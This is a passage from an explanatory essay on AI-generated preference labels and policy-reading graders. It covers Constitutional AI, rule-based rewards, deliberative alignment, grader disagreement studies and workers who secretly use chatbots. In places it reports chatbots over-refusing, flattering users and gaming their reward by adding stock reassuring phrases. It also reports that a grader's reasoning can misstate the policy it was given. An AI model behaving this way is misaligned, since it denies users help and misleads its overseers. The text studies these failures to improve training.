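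In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model received the conversation, both answers and one principle, and chose between the answers. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model assigned to each choice, so the data showed how close each decision was. They trained a reward model on these AI preference labels. They then used its scores in reinforcement learning, in which a chatbot produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

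Much of the data still came from people. The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but human workers made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness that went into the same reward model. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the researchers wrote the principles and the sample critiques. Anthropic tested the method by having workers from Surge AI compare the finished chatbots.

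Anthropic first asked workers to choose the more harmless of two answers, and they often rewarded evasive ones. It then told them to prefer an answer that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. The AI labels needed a similar correction. After too much training, the chatbot became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

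The feedback model's prompt never included the whole constitution. A distinction that appeared in only one of the 16 principles would have influenced about 11,400 of the 182,831 labels. If two principles conflicted, the random draw determined which one applied.

### Specific rules and policy reasoning, 2024

OpenAI's researchers thought a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" left the model too much freedom to decide what counts as harm. They had also run into problems with human labels. When annotators ranked answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some favored answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

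Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore split a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's morals". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where H is a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model, each φ is a probability from the grader (or a combination of several), and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that answers following the policy ranked above answers that broke it.

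For the ibuprofen question, suppose "calculates a dose" is weighted −4 and "refers the parent to the packet" is weighted +2. The first answer calculates the dose and scores 3 for helpfulness. The second quotes the packet and scores 1. If the grader is 95 percent sure of the correct verdict on each statement, the first answer gets 3 − 3.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 and the second gets 1 − 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.7. The second answer scores higher because the policy outweighs the first answer's extra helpfulness, and anyone can see why by looking at the weights.

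This method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so most of the method's advantage over human labels came from avoiding the excessive caution those labels had produced.

Mu and colleagues split up the policy because they had observed that models judged a single specific question more accurately than a whole answer against a long policy. They condensed the policy much as a vendor's project manager would, but they knew what the policy was for. They also checked the result by labeling 518 answers themselves and adjusting the grading prompts to match their labels. The largest grader judged about 94 percent of the individual statements correctly, and the smallest about 44 percent.

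OpenAI then trained chatbots to use the policy in their reasoning. For *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues put the safety policy in a model's prompt and had it reason about which parts applied as it wrote answers. They trained the chatbot on those examples without the policy in the prompt, so that it would learn to recall the rules and reason from them. A second model, given the policy, scored answers during reinforcement learning. No human rater had to label the answers, but the quality of the training depended on how both models interpreted the policy.

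### Labeling with a supplied policy

In the methods above, changing the policy means training the chatbot again. A policy-reading classifier avoids retraining because it takes the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. A user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a label. OpenAI uses a similar model, Safety Reasoner, internally. In some product launches, the company used as much as 16 percent of its total computing for safety reasoning, according to TechInformed.

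OpenAI tested these models by giving them several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3 percent of texts right, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent. Their accuracy on each policy could be much higher. OpenAI's report does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model would need to be right about 86 percent of the time on each to score 46.3 percent overall.

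OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels from the written policy. Examples can show where a line falls more precisely than a definition can, if the people labeling them understand the policy. OpenAI also warned that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can misstate the policy it was given, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the model applied the right rule.

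### What Anthropic does with its 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles. The document lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models.

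In addition to the constitution, Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. A model grading an answer about ibuprofen might therefore need those guidelines too, and someone has to make sure it receives the current version.

Anthropic also still uses human data. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in the constitution. The card also lists work that people do through data platforms: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behavior. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a passage in which Anthropic listed data from labeling services and paid contractors for the Claude 4 models of 2025.

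Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These figures show that a lab can train from a written constitution and still depend on vendors. They do not show how many labels came from contractors, because an exchange is not a preference label and Anthropic's own teams used the same systems.

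| Method | Text behind the AI labels | Work that people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | One of 16 principles at a time | Principles, helpfulness labels, many of the harmful requests |
| Rule-based rewards (2024) | One true-or-false statement at a time | Policy, statements, grading prompts, 518 test labels, helpfulness labels |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | A policy that the user supplies | Writing the policy |
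| Anthropic's current training (2026) | The constitution, at several stages | Constitution, preference selection, safety evaluation, adversarial testing |

### What gets easier

A model can receive the reasons for a rule along with its wording, whereas the workers in the fieldwork seldom received both. Anthropic included its reasons in the new constitution because it expects models to handle unfamiliar situations better if they understand why it wants certain behavior. A stated reason could settle, for example, whether a chatbot may quote the dose on the ibuprofen packet.

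A lab can also apply a policy change faster with an AI grader, by editing the text and running the labeling again. With human labelers, thousands of workers would have to learn the new rule, and 182,831 new comparisons would cost about $183,000 at the price of about $1 that Dzieza reported for a basic preference label in 2023. The lab can store the exact policy, prompt and model version with each AI label, so it can later find every label made under an outdated rule.

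A lab can also repeat the same test on each new model. Anthropic measures how closely its models follow the constitution and reported a particularly high score for Claude Opus 5. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, describes an investigator model that invents situations based on 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. Scores run from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. The choice of areas is sensible, because a model can follow obvious rules without having learned them from the policy. But if the investigator misreads one of the 40 areas, a high score there will mean the tested model shares the misreading.

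Some tests are impractical with human raters. A rater who sees a chatbot agree with a user cannot tell whether it would have agreed whatever the user's opinion was. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a grader compare the chatbot's answer with new answers to the same question with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changed, the original answer was probably flattery.

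### The rewriting that remains

Gaebler and colleagues also show how much rewriting an AI grader can involve. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scale and grading guidance, and then revised the items over several passes. Their experiments used 89 of these, because many of the others concerned behavior that rarely came up. Having a model restate a policy this way carries the risks of repeated retelling, but each item cites its source passage so that a person can check it.

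The rubric items also need weights, which the constitution does not supply. The researchers estimated them by having models rank answers with guidance from the constitution, but the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy, and they had to correct it by hand. In another experiment, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, without changing the rubric's wording. The trained chatbots moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. A lab that publishes its policy but not its rubric weights therefore leaves out part of what determines its chatbot's behavior.

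Several groups of people keep some influence over what the policy means in practice. Policy authors choose the principles, and engineers write the grading prompts and set the weights. Contractors still make many comparisons, and experts write rubrics for professional work, sometimes without having seen the policy.

### When graders read the same policy differently

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had each judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI's chatbots as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. The kappa for all three was 0.42, slightly below the 0.46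 for pairs of researchers in OpenAI's second summarization project, though the tasks were very different.

One answer used a simplified example to explain how a bank might assess loan applications. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational, but o3 treated it as financial advice and faulted it for not including a disclaimer or referring the user to a professional. Another user wanted a homeschooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted the chatbot's outline because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions breached factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than carelessness. No grader was consistently the strictest.

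The test exaggerates how often graders would disagree about ordinary conversations, because the researchers had models write requests that set two values against each other and concentrated on those where chatbots gave very different answers. The graders also date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer plain mistakes. But if the Model Spec does not settle whether a loan example needs a disclaimer, a more capable model cannot find the answer there either.

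The graders passed some answers that differed greatly in quality. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders judged every answer compliant. A lab that trained its chatbot on those verdicts alone would reward these answers equally, with or without the suggestions.

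Other disagreements concern which principle should take priority. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label, by a person or a model, is an act of interpretation, because principles such as "avoid harm" do not specify how to weigh them against others. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured these choices in two public datasets of human safety labels. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers and judge which one each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs, and the researchers used those cases to work out how human labelers and several models ranked the principles.

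On Anthropic's dataset, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 put between 35 and 53 percent of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human ranking. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. On the other dataset, the models reversed only 16 to 25 percent of the pairs. Replacing human raters with a model can therefore change a policy's priorities even if its text stays the same.

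Buyl and colleagues also found that the human labels in Anthropic's dataset contradicted the principles in 28.9 percent of the cases where no two principles conflicted. This is weak evidence that the workers disobeyed, because the principles came from a different project and Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own idea of harm. GPT-4o also judged what each principle favored, and some of its judgments may have been wrong.

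### Methods borrowed from courts

Judges have long had to apply vague laws to cases that legislators did not foresee. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that courts have precedents, appeals and records of legislative debate to limit how far interpretations diverge, while the usual AI training methods have none of these. They had five open-weight models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution, one rule at a time.

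For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. If each model independently reached the usual verdict 87 percent of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the cases. For two rules, including one that required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models failed to agree in more than 85 percent of conversations. Under the same assumption of independence, each model would have reached the usual verdict only about 68 percent of the time.

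The researchers measured disagreement with entropy,

D = −Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the share of judgments for each verdict. If five judges each give one yes-or-no verdict, D is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, most of them based on specific principles that courts use. One was to read the rule narrowly, staying close to its words, and another was to read it broadly, following its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the models were given no method. Many methods reduced entropy for a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

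A second approach changes the rule instead. One model simulates twelve readers who use different methods, and another rewrites the rule until those readers agree more often. He and colleagues report that this also made judgments significantly more consistent. A rewrite that readers agree on can still depart from policy intent, as the "no medical content" slide did. The researchers' formula for the best set of rules can penalize departures from the original wording, but a lab would still need its policy team to approve each rewrite.

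Labs may find precedent easier to copy. A policy team could record its decision on the packet and the reason for it, then give that record to every grader along with the rule. The 518 answers that OpenAI's researchers labeled served a similar purpose for their grading prompts.

### One misreading in every label

Using a single grader removes disagreement between raters, but it also makes the result depend on one interpretation. Suppose an ambiguous rule has a 30 percent chance of misleading any careful reader. If 1,000 people each label one answer independently, about 300 labels will be wrong, which weakens the reward, but the majority will still favor the right answer. If one model labels all 1,000 answers using the same reading, there is a 70 percent chance that every label is right and a 30 percent chance that every label is wrong. The expected number of errors is still 300, but a misreading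 by the model would reverse the reward.

Using the same model to check the labels will not reveal the mistake. In Buyl and colleagues' study, GPT-4o contradicted the consensus of the principles less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4o's rate was so low because it had also judged what each principle favored, so its answers were mostly being compared with its own earlier judgments.

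Disagreement between graders from different companies can expose a doubtful reading of the policy, but someone then has to decide what the disagreement means. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI chatbots gave problematic answers to the same request. Among the requests that divided the chatbots most, the rate was 9.7 percent when a majority of graders had to object to an answer, and 49.4 percent when one objection was enough. A lab could send the answers its graders disagree on to the policy team, so that the team uses its limited time on cases the text leaves open. This would not catch mistakes that all the graders share.

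Training can also amplify a grader's small misreading of the policy. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot toward whatever scores well, as it did with the reassuring phrases in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. If a grader gives a little extra credit for the words "ask your doctor", the chatbot may start adding them to answers about sunscreen. Once noticed, though, the error is easier to correct in an AI grader than in a human workforce, because the lab can change one prompt and relabel everything.

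### Chatbots that workers use in secret

Raters sometimes have a model do their work without the lab's knowledge. Workers on several projects have admitted this to reporters, including the Kenyan annotator who had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers. Contractors for OpenAI have lost their jobs over it.

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. From recorded keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. Only 44 people took part. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30 percent of workers used one when the researchers gave no instructions about it. Asking workers not to, and making it harder by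 blocking copy and paste, cut that share roughly in half. Chatbots summarize well and workers find the task slow, so these rates may not apply to choosing between two answers. The rates could also be higher now, because chatbots have become much better and more common since 2023.

The main advantage of official AI labeling is that the lab can give its grader the full policy. A worker who secretly uses a chatbot has only the vendor's instructions, and may paste in just the two answers. The chatbot then fills the gaps with its own defaults, which differ between companies. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. If a contractor happens to use a competitor's chatbot, the lab's own chatbot could therefore learn that product's priorities.

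A short slide can do more damage when a chatbot labels from it than when a person does. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to interpret most rules broadly, and a broad interpretation of "no medical content" excludes the table on the packet. Suppose informed raters choose the packet answer 75 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the labels secretly come from chatbots that are given only the slide and always choose the refusal. The packet answer's share falls to 52.5 percent, and its advantage in the reward model shrinks from 1.1 to 0.1.

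Agreement scores would not catch workers who paste the vendor's slide into a chatbot, because those who use the same chatbot will often get the same label. Written explanations are a weaker safeguard than they used to be, since a chatbot can produce those too. A lab could have several popular chatbots label its test items using only the slide, then look for raters whose labels match the chatbots' even where the slide leads to the wrong answer. A match would not prove that a rater had cheated, because an honest person with the same slide might make the same mistake. Either way, the lab would learn that the slide needs correcting.
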